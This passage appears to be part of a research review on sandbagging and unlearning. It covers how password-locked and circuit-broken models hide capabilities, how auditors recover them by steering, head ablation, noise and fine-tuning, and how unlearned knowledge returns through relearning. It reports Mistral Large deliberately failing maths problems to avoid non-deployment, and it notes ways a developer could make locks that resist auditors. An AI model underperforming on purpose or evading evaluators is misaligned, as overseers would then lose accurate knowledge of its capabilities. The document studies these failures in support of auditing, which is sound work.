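Testers could look for the direction with harmless questions. When a lock covered both school science and the biology part of WMDP, the direction found with science questions also restored the answers about hazardous biology. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise found that unlocking a model on one subject carries over to other subjects. Harmless questions may not help against a narrow lock, because a model locked only on hazardous biology answers science questions as well as it can, which leaves the tester nothing to compare.

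The direction also depends on how the lock was made. Le and colleagues took a direction from a model instructed to underperform and applied it to a fine-tuned lock in the same model, where it recovered about 0% of the gap. An auditor therefore can't expect directions from instructed models to open other kinds of lock.

### Locks that act across many layers

A circuit-broken lock resists these edits because there is no single place to intervene. In Tan and colleagues' version, training changed the model's states throughout the layers from 30 to 80% of the way up the network. When the password is missing, each of these layers distorts the whole state. If a tester repairs the state after one layer, the next layer can still detect that the password is missing and distorts the state again.

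Le and colleagues also tried more elaborate repairs, fitting a separate map for each layer to turn locked states into unlocked ones. The repaired states closely resembled the real unlocked states, but the maps recovered at most 2% of the gap.

Scoring only the answer letter can make an edit look more successful than it is. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, reference-grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues checked only which letter the model rated most likely. But much of the text the model wrote was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they required a coherent answer.

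Tan and colleagues did open circuit-broken locks completely by replaying the model's internal record of the password. For each token, an attention head computes a *key*, which determines how much attention later tokens pay to that token, and a *value*, which is the information they copy from it. Tan and colleagues ran the model on the password, saved the keys and values from every layer, and inserted them while the model processed a question that lacked the password. R was 1.00 for both the ordinary and the circuit-broken password locks in all three models.

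They also proved that this had to happen. Later tokens receive the same information from the saved keys and values as from a password in the prompt, so the two computations are identical except for rounding errors. However, a tester would already need the password to carry out the procedure.

The tests with wrong passwords are more useful to auditors. The real password was "DEPLOYMENT-7731" between two vertical bars. Saved keys and values from "DEPLOYMENT-0000" or the unrelated "GALVANIZE-9137", both also between bars, gave an R of about 1.0. Those from the correct password without the bars gave only 0.6 to 0.7. By the same proof, typing one of the wrong passwords before the question would have opened the lock without access to the model's internals.

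The models probably accepted wrong passwords because their training data contained only the correct password or no password, so they never had to tell passwords apart. A developer could presumably fix this by including wrong passwords in the training data. Until developers are known to do so, audits could include trying many strings in common formats, which takes little effort.

Circuit breaking can weaken the hidden skill that the developer wants to keep. In 2 of the 15 runs, it reduced accuracy with the password to 59% and 67%, compared with 84 to 98% in the others. But a developer who keeps the second stage of training in a detachable adapter, as Le and colleagues did, can undo the lock far more easily than an auditor can. The developer only has to remove a single file, even though the lock can be spread across many layers of the model the auditor examines.

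### Connections between attention heads

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues looked for locks in a different place, in the way attention heads work together. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, they borrowed a method from neuroscience, where researchers map which brain regions are active at the same time. They proceeded as follows:

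1. Give a model 400 MMLU questions twice, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with a prompt that encourages wrong answers. Record the output of every head at the last token.
2. For each pair of heads, measure how closely their outputs vary together from question to question.
3. Draw a connection between the 25% of pairs with the strongest relationship.
4. Sort the heads into groups, using honest answers to a separate set of questions, and count how many connections each head has within its own group.

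The strength of the relationship between heads i and j in step 2 is

S_ij = −½ Σ log(1 − ρ_r²)

where each ρ_r is the correlation between one combination of the first head's outputs and the best-matching combination of the second head's. S is zero if the heads vary independently, and it grows rapidly as a correlation approaches 1.

Connections within groups of heads became less common under sandbagging in all 16 comparisons, which covered four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters and four methods of sorting heads into groups. The drops ranged from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. With one method in Mistral-24B, for example, these connections fell from 7.0% to 5.9% of all the connections a head could have. Rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by at most 0.24 points, so a change of wording alone would not produce drops this large. The 16 comparisons are not independent, though,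 because all four methods sorted the same heads using the same recordings.

Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections within their groups. This raised scores, whereas switching off heads that carry a skill lowers them. Mistral-24B's accuracy on MMLU rose from about 24% to 53%, and Qwen3-32B's from 27% to 65%. Switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points across the 16 combinations of model and sorting method, so these heads mattered much more for underperforming than for answering.

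Adding prompting to the ablation sometimes lowered scores. Mistral-24B reached 53% on MMLU with ablation alone, but only 37% with prefilling added and 19% with five correct examples added to the prompt. Niyigaba and colleagues correctly report that the ablation still improved the results of both prompting methods.

### Do the selected heads open trained locks?

In those experiments, a prompt made the models underperform. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, which have their locks in the weights. For these tests they added a trained version of their method, which starts with the selected heads switched off and learns a small adjustment to each head from a few correct examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

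| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Prefilling and ablation | 57.6 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.7 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Five examples and ablation | 58.4 | 52.7 | 27.0 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning (better of two kinds) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 58.4 | 34.0 |
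| Learned adjustment to heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Niyigaba and colleagues emphasise that, on the password-locked models, the learned adjustment recovered far more performance than fine-tuning did. However, putting five examples in the prompt did even better on the base model and equally well on the instruction-trained one, and it required no training or access to the network's internals. Adding ablation to either prompting method gained at most 1.4 points. The scores are consistent with a 370-question test, in which case the largest gain was five more correct answers.

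The learned adjustment came first only on the circuit-broken model trained to follow instructions. It beat fine-tuning there by about 5 points, which is suggestive at best because fine-tuning results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 11 points.

Fine-tuning performed far worse than in earlier work. Le and colleagues used it to recover at least 90% of the gap on every password-locked model they tried. The most likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used too few examples. Their table does not give the number, but their main experiments used four, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions.

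Another experiment by Niyigaba and colleagues supports this. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-32B under a sandbagging prompt. With four examples, the model scored 63.6% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 19 points. With 16 examples, it scored 73.8%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and overtook the learned adjustment, which reached 71.5%.

The subject of the examples may also have contributed. The examples came from MMLU, whereas *The Elicitation Game* used WMDP questions for its locked models. The table doesn't name its benchmark, but if it was WMDP, the models may have learned from the MMLU examples without changing whatever suppressed their answers about hazardous subjects.

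Examples in the prompt may have worked so well on the password locks because the Mistral models weren't trained to resist them. When Greenblatt and colleagues built their MMLU lock, they trained the model to answer badly even when the prompt contained a correct example. Without such training, any unfamiliar text before the question might weaken the lock, much as wrong passwords unlocked Tan and colleagues' models.

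How Niyigaba and colleagues selected heads may also limit what their method can find. To avoid using the password, they substituted a prefilled run for an honest one and looked for heads that behaved differently in it. It is therefore unsurprising that the learned adjustment reached roughly the same accuracy as prefilling on three of the four models.

The choice of heads made a large difference in a few other cases. In nine locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues compared their selection with a simpler one based on how much each head's activity changed. Theirs did better in all nine, by 50 points in one model and 32 in another, but by less than 4 points in six. For Cedar, the broadly locked model from the UK AI Security Institute's audit, accuracy was 80.6% with their selection and 73.5% with the simpler one.

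### Adding noise to the weights

A tester can also disrupt a lock without knowing where it is. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added a small random number to every weight of a model and tested it again. They reasoned that noise should almost never make an honest model much better, but that it might damage a mechanism for underperforming before it damages the skill. They tried about 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers, and calculated an *improvement ratio*:

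φ = m / b

where b is the accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy of any noisy version. Picking the best of some 500 results makes a ratio slightly above 1 likely even for an honest model. Honest models had ratios from 1.00 to 1.14, and sandbagging models from 1.18 to 10.3.

The largest ratios are misleading because most of these models had instructions to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. If such a model scores 2.5% and the noise makes it guess at random among four options, its score rises to 25%, a ratio of 10, without showing any knowledge. Mathematics problems without answer options are better evidence because guessing doesn't help. On these, a password-locked model with 7 billion parameters had an average ratio of 5.0 without its password and 1.0 with it.

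Tice and colleagues also tested a case in which nobody told the model to underperform. Before a mathematics test, Mistral Large looked through some files and found a note in which a developer said the model would not be deployed if it did too well. It then solved 20 of 30 problems and wrote in its reasoning that it was giving wrong answers to stay below the threshold. Two noisy versions solved all 30 and did not mention the note. The sample is small, but this case is more like a model deciding to underperform than any of the trained locks are.

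Noise worked poorly in later tests on trained locks. It recovered between 0 and 3% of the gap in Le and colleagues' eleven models, and the Mistral models in the table above still scored at or below chance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where its locked models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well, too small a difference to identify a locked model. The same researchers had typically seen ratios of about 2 in models instructed to underperform.

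Noise thus seems better at making a model ignore something in its prompt than at removing a habit learned in training. Its main advantages are that it requires no honest run and no correct examples. However, the test must be repeated several hundred times, which would be expensive when a model works for hours on each task.

### Steering models that recognise a test

A model might underperform only when it recognises an evaluation. Tan and colleagues' evaluation lock is a simple version of this behaviour. Their edit undid the lock in 13 of 15 runs, even though the wording of the test announcement had not appeared in training.

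Other researchers have tried to suppress a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues on a model organism that behaved differently during evaluations. Hua and colleagues steered the model along a direction that separates evaluation from deployment, and it acted more as it would in deployment, although the prompt still contained signs of a test.

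Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reconstructed Hua and colleagues' direction in six ordinary open models, using the same 16 pairs of prompts. These prompts tell the model that it is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In every model, at least one layer's direction distinguished benchmark questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Steering towards "evaluation" made models comment more often that they were being tested, but steering towards "deployment" did not consistently reduce such comments, mainly because there were few to begin with. Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness. Strong steering also broke some models, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty replies.

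Steering may change a model's behaviour for reasons other than its awareness of being tested. Feng and colleagues found 5,000 neurons associated with comments about being tested and fixed their activations at an average value. The share of answers with such comments, which had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across models and benchmarks, fell to at most 1.4%. But one of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, and the loss of the comments explained only 4 to 10% of that change. Part of the neurons' output lay along a direction that produces refusals, and when Feng and colleagues preserved that part, about half of the lost refusals returned.

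Refusals count as failures in dangerous-capability tests. If a score rises after a tester suppresses the model's awareness of being tested, the model may have stopped hiding a skill, or it may just have become more willing to help. The higher score would therefore be weak evidence that the model had been underperforming on purpose.

Other attempts had mixed effects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering three layers of Llama-3.1-8B made the model worse at telling evaluation from deployment and modestly reduced its general accuracy. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing evaluation awareness in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model hardly changed how often it favoured its own survival. However, keywords that suggest awareness had appeared in only 0.8% of its answers, so there was little to suppress. These studies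 measured attitudes, refusals and comments about tests, so they don't show whether the same steering would reveal a hidden dangerous capability.

### What auditors would need outside the laboratory

The most successful edits copy a value from a run in which the same model answers honestly. Tan and colleagues obtained that run with the password or an honest prompt, but a tester who had either could use it directly in the evaluation. Le and colleagues also tried to calculate, without the password, which direction of change in the model's state would make correct answers to harmless questions more likely. This recovered only about 28% of the gap on WMDP.

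The testers in the UK AI Security Institute's audit had the same problem. They told each model to make true or false statements as an honest or dishonest character, trained a simple classifier on its activations, and then used the classifier to look for signs of dishonesty during the evaluations. The classifier correctly gave Cedar high scores. It failed on Oak, the model locked only on hacking exercises, and it reacted to double negatives, which the opposing team had trained a benign model to overuse. The testers did not trust the classifier enough to act on its correct result on Cedar. Different kinds of lock use different directions, so the direction learned from instructed dishonesty may not be the one a given lock uses.

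Most of the evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions, which suit these methods because the model answers in one token. The lock has to act by then, and the tester knows where in the text to look. In longer answers, the suppression may be spread over many tokens. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four models that underperformed while writing freely, and they could unlock only one without making its writing worse. Their successes with code show that the methods can sometimes work on longer answers, but programs of a few lines are much simpler than a plan for a cyberattack.

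In nearly all of these cases, researchers built the lock or told the model to underperform. Mistral Large is the main exception, but researchers planted the note in that case. A dishonest developer could choose circuit breaking because it resists the edits described here. Suppression that arises by accident or from a model's own aims would not have been chosen for that resistance, so it might be easier to undo. But Le and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether a fixed edit could undo naturally occurring sandbagging.

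## Unlearned models and how fast they relearn

Unlike a lock, unlearning is meant to remove a capability. But if it only suppresses hazardous knowledge, an honest developer may release a model whose low test scores are as misleading as a locked model's. Researchers check for this by training the unlearned model briefly and measuring how fast the knowledge returns. With most methods, much of it returns within a few training steps, though some methods that use more compute withstand far more retraining.

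### Gradient ascent and RMU

Ordinary training changes a model's weights to make its training text more probable. *Gradient ascent* does the reverse for a *forget set*, a collection of text that contains the unwanted knowledge. It minimises

L = E[log π(x)], averaged over the texts x in the forget set

where π(x) is the probability the model assigns to a text. This quantity has no lower limit, so the training can keep making the text less probable until the model no longer writes coherently. A variant called *gradient difference* tries to prevent this by also training normally on a *retain set* of harmless text.

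RMU, which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, works on the model's activations instead of its answers. It picks a random direction u at the start and trains the model so that hazardous text pushes the residual stream at a chosen layer towards that direction:

L = E_forget[Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²] + α·E_retain[Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²]

Here h(t) and h₀(t) are the states of the model and the original model at token t, c sets how far the push goes, and α sets the weight of the second term. That term keeps the states on harmless text close to the original model's. On hazardous text, the later layers receive mostly noise, so the model can do little more than guess, and its WMDP score falls to near chance.

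In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a close variant that adds the random vector to the original state. The variant lowered the average score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on WMDP biology and cybersecurity from 54.4% to 25.6%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. The choice of direction hardly mattered. When they used a direction associated with truthful answers, the WMDP score fell to 28.2%. But the direction had to stay the same throughout training. With a new random vector at every step, the pushes cancelled out and the score fell only to 53.1%.

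These results suggest that such methods suppress the knowledge without erasing it, and Dang and colleagues accept that their variants may be "superficial masking". The suppression may depend on a single direction at a single layer, even if the knowledge is less concentrated. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) removed specific directions from the model's activations and recovered most of the knowledge that RMU had hidden.

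### The relearning test

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the unlearned model on a small set of texts and then test it on the hazardous questions again. Fine-tuning on the hazardous material is the strongest attack, but it may teach the model the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by splitting the facts into two groups that shared as little information as possible. They made the model unlearn both groups, fine-tuned it on one and tested it on the other. Knowing the date of one event does not reveal the date of an unrelated one, so if the model can answer questions about the second group again, it must still have had those facts after unlearning.

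According to Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88%. Xiao and colleagues ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B after RMU, fine-tuning on 80% of the facts and testing on the other 20%:

| Facts to forget | Original | After RMU | After relearning other facts | Recovery R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 0.90 |
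| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 0.62 |
| Dates of 20th-century events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 0.88 |

In these runs, RMU also lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to between 45.5% and 56.8%, so some of the recovery may have come from repairing the model's general ability to answer questions.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as recovering a capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried several learning rates and reported the result from whichever recovered the most. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) reported the best accuracy at any point during fine-tuning. These choices are sensible for a safety test because an attacker could do the same, but picking the best of several results makes recovery look slightly better than it is. Speed matters as much as the final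 score, because any capable model can learn biology if someone trains it on enough biology.

### Public text that doesn't contain the answers

An attacker may not have any hazardous text to train on. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore used general public information in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They chose 15 WMDP questions, collected public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write background paragraphs from the articles. They checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on this text and had them write answers to 70 WMDP questions without seeing the multiple-choice options. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

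A model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 1.27 on average before this fine-tuning and 6.2 after it. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to unlearn the material from Zephyr-7B, which had originally scored 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered the score to between 1 and 1.67. Fine-tuning on the public text then raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2, recovering about 83% to 85% of the lost score.

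These numbers are less conclusive than they look, because GPT-4 judged each answer's overall quality and may have counted fluency and relevance as well as accuracy. Before relearning, one of the models answered a question about influenza with disconnected fragments of words. Fine-tuning such a model on any fluent text about viruses might raise its score somewhat, even if it then got some details wrong.

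Two other experiments by Hu and colleagues avoid this problem because they have exact answers. In one, they made Llama-2-7B unlearn the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on passages with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When the unlearning was light, the fine-tuned model produced Hermione's name in over 70% of tests. Longer unlearning made the name harder to recover.

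The other experiment helps explain why related text works. The model memorised lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". After unlearning, it never produced the pair. Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the lists, cut off at "Anthony" so that "Mark" never appeared after it. When each original list had contained the pair seven times, the model completed it in every test. It did so in 23% of tests with three repetitions and in none with one.

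Unlearning had made each name less probable but left the association between them intact, so restoring the first name also restored the second. Hazardous knowledge may return in the same way if relearning basic facts about a virus brings back more dangerous ones. Hazardous knowledge would then be easier to recover the more closely it is connected to harmless knowledge, and most hazardous biology is closely connected to ordinary biology.

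### Model tampering as an evaluation tool

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of unlearning methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology, and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. With one model from another group, this gave them 65 models. They attacked each one in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's weights or activations.

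The table shows WMDP biology scores for the best version from five of the methods. Representation rerouting is a form of circuit breaking, and TAR trains a model to withstand simulated tampering. The last column shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test with long written answers.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
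| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering brought the other three methods back to 64 or 65%. The fine-tuning attacks, which were the most effective, used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. The examples were biology papers, some of them from the forget set, but one update to the weights can hardly have taught the model that much biology. Only TAR resisted tampering, but the model's poor long answers suggest that TAR had damaged it too badly for this resistance to be useful.

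Prompt attacks recovered very little. They also raised the original model's score by 5 points, so a small gain on an unlearned model may reflect better test-taking. The low score after unlearning may therefore be fairly accurate for a model that people can use only through a website, but it is badly misleading for one whose weights anyone can download.

The result for representation rerouting differs from that of Le and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning recovered little of the capability they had locked with circuit breaking. The reason is unclear because the two studies used different models and training data. But circuit breaking evidently does not guarantee resistance to fine-tuning.

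Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could help evaluators who worry about prompts that nobody has thought of yet. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning raised the score at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack that they did not share with the rest of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack in 60 of the 65.

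An evaluator could thus treat the score after fine-tuning as a rough ceiling on what clever prompts might extract, though the exceptions show that prompts sometimes exceed it. All 65 models also descend from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and most are successive versions from the same few training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would. Tampering results only modestly improved Che and colleagues' predictions of the worst prompt attack. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation rose from 0.77 with prompts alone to 0.83 when they could also choose tampering attacks.

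### When unrelated data and prompting recover little

Fine-tuning on unrelated material has had mixed results. Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the knowledge hidden by RMU with only ten unrelated examples. Jin and colleagues' conventional RMU model also regained most of its biology score after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, although they used far more text.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment with first names, the text had to be more closely related. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" and gibberish each restored the forgotten pair in only 9% of tests. Lists of women's names restored it in 20% of tests, and English text ending in "Anthony" restored it in all of them.

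Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, report a more striking failure with Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters. They combined gradient difference with a technique that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%, a recovery of 0.07. In a similar run, fine-tuning on harmless text from the retain set raised accuracy from 37.8% to 46.9%, a recovery of 0.22.

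Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is important because they deliberately restricted the data in these tests, and in their main experiments as little as 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The unlearning also substantially reduced accuracy on text the model was supposed to retain, from 65.5% to 51.4%.

Their main experiments show that a model can recover even after it looks completely broken. They applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B for 100 consecutive removal requests, with small or large training steps, and then fine-tuned the model on the forgotten text.

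| Size of training steps | Forgotten text: original → unlearned → relearned | Retained text: original → unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|
| Small (3 × 10⁻⁶) | 78.9% → 16.8% → 80.8% | 65.5% → 14.4% → 65.2% |
| Large (3 × 10⁻⁵) | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |

The first column of results proves little, because the model was fine-tuned on the same text. The second is much better evidence, because the retained text was not in the fine-tuning data. When gradient ascent used small steps, accuracy on that text also returned to almost its original level, so the model must have kept the ability. Gradient ascent with large steps destroyed the ability, along with everything else.

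Xu and colleagues could not restore these broken but recoverable models by using adversarial prompts, including five worked examples in the prompt, or storing the weights at lower precision, which can sometimes undo unlearning. These methods presumably failed because they change the weights slightly or not at all. Some password-locked models showed the opposite pattern, so an evaluator who does not know what is suppressing a capability needs to try both prompting and fine-tuning.

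Hu and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU easily relearned to answer multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences about the same material. High multiple-choice scores after relearning may therefore overstate how much practical help the model could give.

Xu and colleagues could predict which models would recover by measuring how far their internal states had moved from the original model's. Before any relearning, the average distance was about 133 in the model that never recovered and 10 to 12 in those that did. This measurement requires the original model, which a developer has but an outside auditor often won't.

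### One shared inhibitor or several narrow ones

Qian and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on some facts brings back others because ordinary unlearning installs an *inhibitor*, a mechanism that suppresses all the unwanted knowledge at once. Fine-tuning on any part of that knowledge would disable the inhibitor, so the rest would return too. The inhibitor would then be a kind of lock that the developer installed unintentionally. This explanation would also fit Che and colleagues' finding that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked, which suggests that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

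To test the idea, Qian and colleagues tried to install several inhibitors. Their method, *layered unlearning*, randomly divides the questions into groups A, B and C and proceeds in stages:

1. Unlearn A while training the model to retain B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while retaining C.
3. Unlearn all three.

The first stage requires a mechanism that suppresses A alone, and the second requires one that suppresses A and B but not C. If all of these mechanisms remain at the end, fine-tuning on C should disable only the last mechanism and leave A and B suppressed. Fine-tuning on A should disable all of them.

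The results for Zephyr-7B on WMDP roughly fit this prediction. The table compares ordinary and layered RMU after fine-tuning on one group's multiple-choice questions or on raw text about the same subjects.

| Fine-tuned on → tested on | Questions: ordinary | Questions: layered | Raw text: ordinary | Raw text: layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| C → B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
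| B → A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A → B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A → C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B → C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

Layering protected the groups the model unlearned earlier, but not the later ones. The protection was strongest for A after fine-tuning on C, when accuracy on A stayed close to guessing. Since the groups were random, the difference cannot be due to their subjects. Fine-tuning on raw text undid much of the protection, perhaps because it restores the model's internal states more directly than short questions do.

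The experiment supports the idea of separate inhibitors but does not locate them in Zephyr. Qian and colleagues came closer to locating the source of resistance in a one-layer transformer of 4,288 parameters that had learned a language of three tokens. After ordinary unlearning, retraining on one token's patterns raised accuracy on another's to 78%. When they first replaced the attention weights with those from a model that had undergone layered unlearning, accuracy reached only 55%, close to the layered model's 53%. Replacing the weights that translate tokens into numbers and back did not make the model more resistant. The resistance was therefore mostly in the attention weights, though this model is far too simple to show where resistance would be in a large one.

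Layering would help a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor. Only the developer knows the order of the groups, so an auditor who happened to fine-tune on the last group could conclude that the first was gone. Fine-tuning on examples from the whole hazardous domain, in several formats, reduces this risk.

### Dominant and minor directions

Xiao and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the geometry of the model's activations. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations vary most from text to text. A few *dominant* directions account for most of the variation, and many *minor* ones account for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed activations along the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes.

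They derived an approximate formula for how much of the change along direction k an attacker reverses after T steps:

recovery along k ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% of the change along the second. The derivation treats training as approximately linear, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

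If this account is correct, the details of many hazardous facts survive in the minor directions, which unlearning barely changes, and relearning only has to reset a few dominant directions that many facts share. The suppression would then be much more concentrated than the knowledge. This is compatible with the inhibitor hypothesis, since the inhibitor might act on the shared directions.

To test the explanation, Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant directions from the unlearning objective, so that training had to change the minor ones. Adding this to RMU barely changed the biology score after relearning, which was 48.7%, compared with 49.8% for RMU alone. The method worked much better with two other techniques. One pushes the outputs of the MLPs away from their original values, and the other, CIR, removes dominant components from the weight updates.

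| Unlearning method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP method alone | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With CIR and minor directions | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The original scores were 64.0% and 57.6%, so the last version recovered only 9% and 18% of the gap. Its MMLU score stayed within a point of the original. CIR produced most of the improvement, but it also works by avoiding dominant components, so the results together support the explanation.

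A control experiment gives more direct support. Xiao and colleagues removed 32 less dominant or random directions from the cybersecurity objective instead of the 32 most dominant. Relearning then raised the scores to 36.9% and 37.6%, compared with 31.6% when the most dominant directions were removed. This difference of 5 to 6 points in the final scores is a fairer measure than the gains they emphasise, which were 5.7 points in their version and more than 17 in the controls. The gains exaggerate the difference because the controls started at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of their rise required no knowledge.

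### Unlearning at the place where facts enter

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues tried to make unlearning last by targeting the parts of the network that supply a fact. They distinguished two stages in recalling, for example, which sport an athlete plays. Some MLP layers first look up the sport and add it to the residual stream. Later components then extract it and turn it into an answer.

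Common localization methods, which change a component's activity and measure the effect on the answer, tend to pick out the extraction stage. To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where their accuracy rose sharply. They then edited which sport three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters associated with 16 or 64 athletes, changing similar numbers of weights at each location.

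Retraining the models on the correct sports of half the athletes restored as much as 63% of the forgotten information about the other half after edits to the extraction stage, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. If these figures are plain accuracies, 20% is compatible with no remaining knowledge, because guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time. Classifiers applied to the early layers also found the correct sport almost 100% of the time after some edits to the extraction stage, but much less often after edits to the lookup layers.

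This partly answers Hase and colleagues' doubts about whether localization helps with editing. Locating the source of a fact can help a great deal, though locating a component that affects the answer may be of little use. Editing the source damages the capability itself, while editing the other component breaks a route to it.

The evidence is narrow, however, because this was the only editing task Guo and colleagues tried that gave an informative relearning test. Relearning was too easy when they had changed the facts for every athlete in a sport, and it failed on a broader set of facts whichever part of the model they had edited. They did not test hazardous knowledge, which would probably be harder to target, since Bair and colleagues found no small set of attention heads responsible for it in Llama-3.1-8B.

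### Distillation and filtered training data

Even perfect behaviour after unlearning does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Lee and colleagues trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another, the *oracle*, only on English. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle until the two gave nearly identical outputs in both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster. Relearning speed therefore revealed a difference that could not have been found beforehand by examining only the models' answers.

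A third model started from random weights and also learned to imitate the oracle. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called *distillation*, and it seems to pass on the teacher's behavior but not the capabilities the teacher has without showing them. Distillation also worked with a teacher that had undergone ordinary unlearning. The new model relearned far more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Results were weaker when the unlearning had gone badly, as with RMU on an arithmetic task.

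Distilling into a fresh network costs a lot of computing power. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They replaced its weights θ with

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. With α at 0 the model is unchanged, and with both α and β at 1 it starts again from random weights. At the strongest settings, this was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and needed 60 to 80% of the computing power.

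On WMDP, Lee and colleagues could run only a mild version. They shrank every weight of Gemma-2-2B by a quarter, then repaired the model with text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. Relearning slowed, but the MMLU score fell by almost 5%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. It is still uncertain whether full distillation would remove hazardous knowledge from a large commercial model as thoroughly as it removed Korean from a small one.

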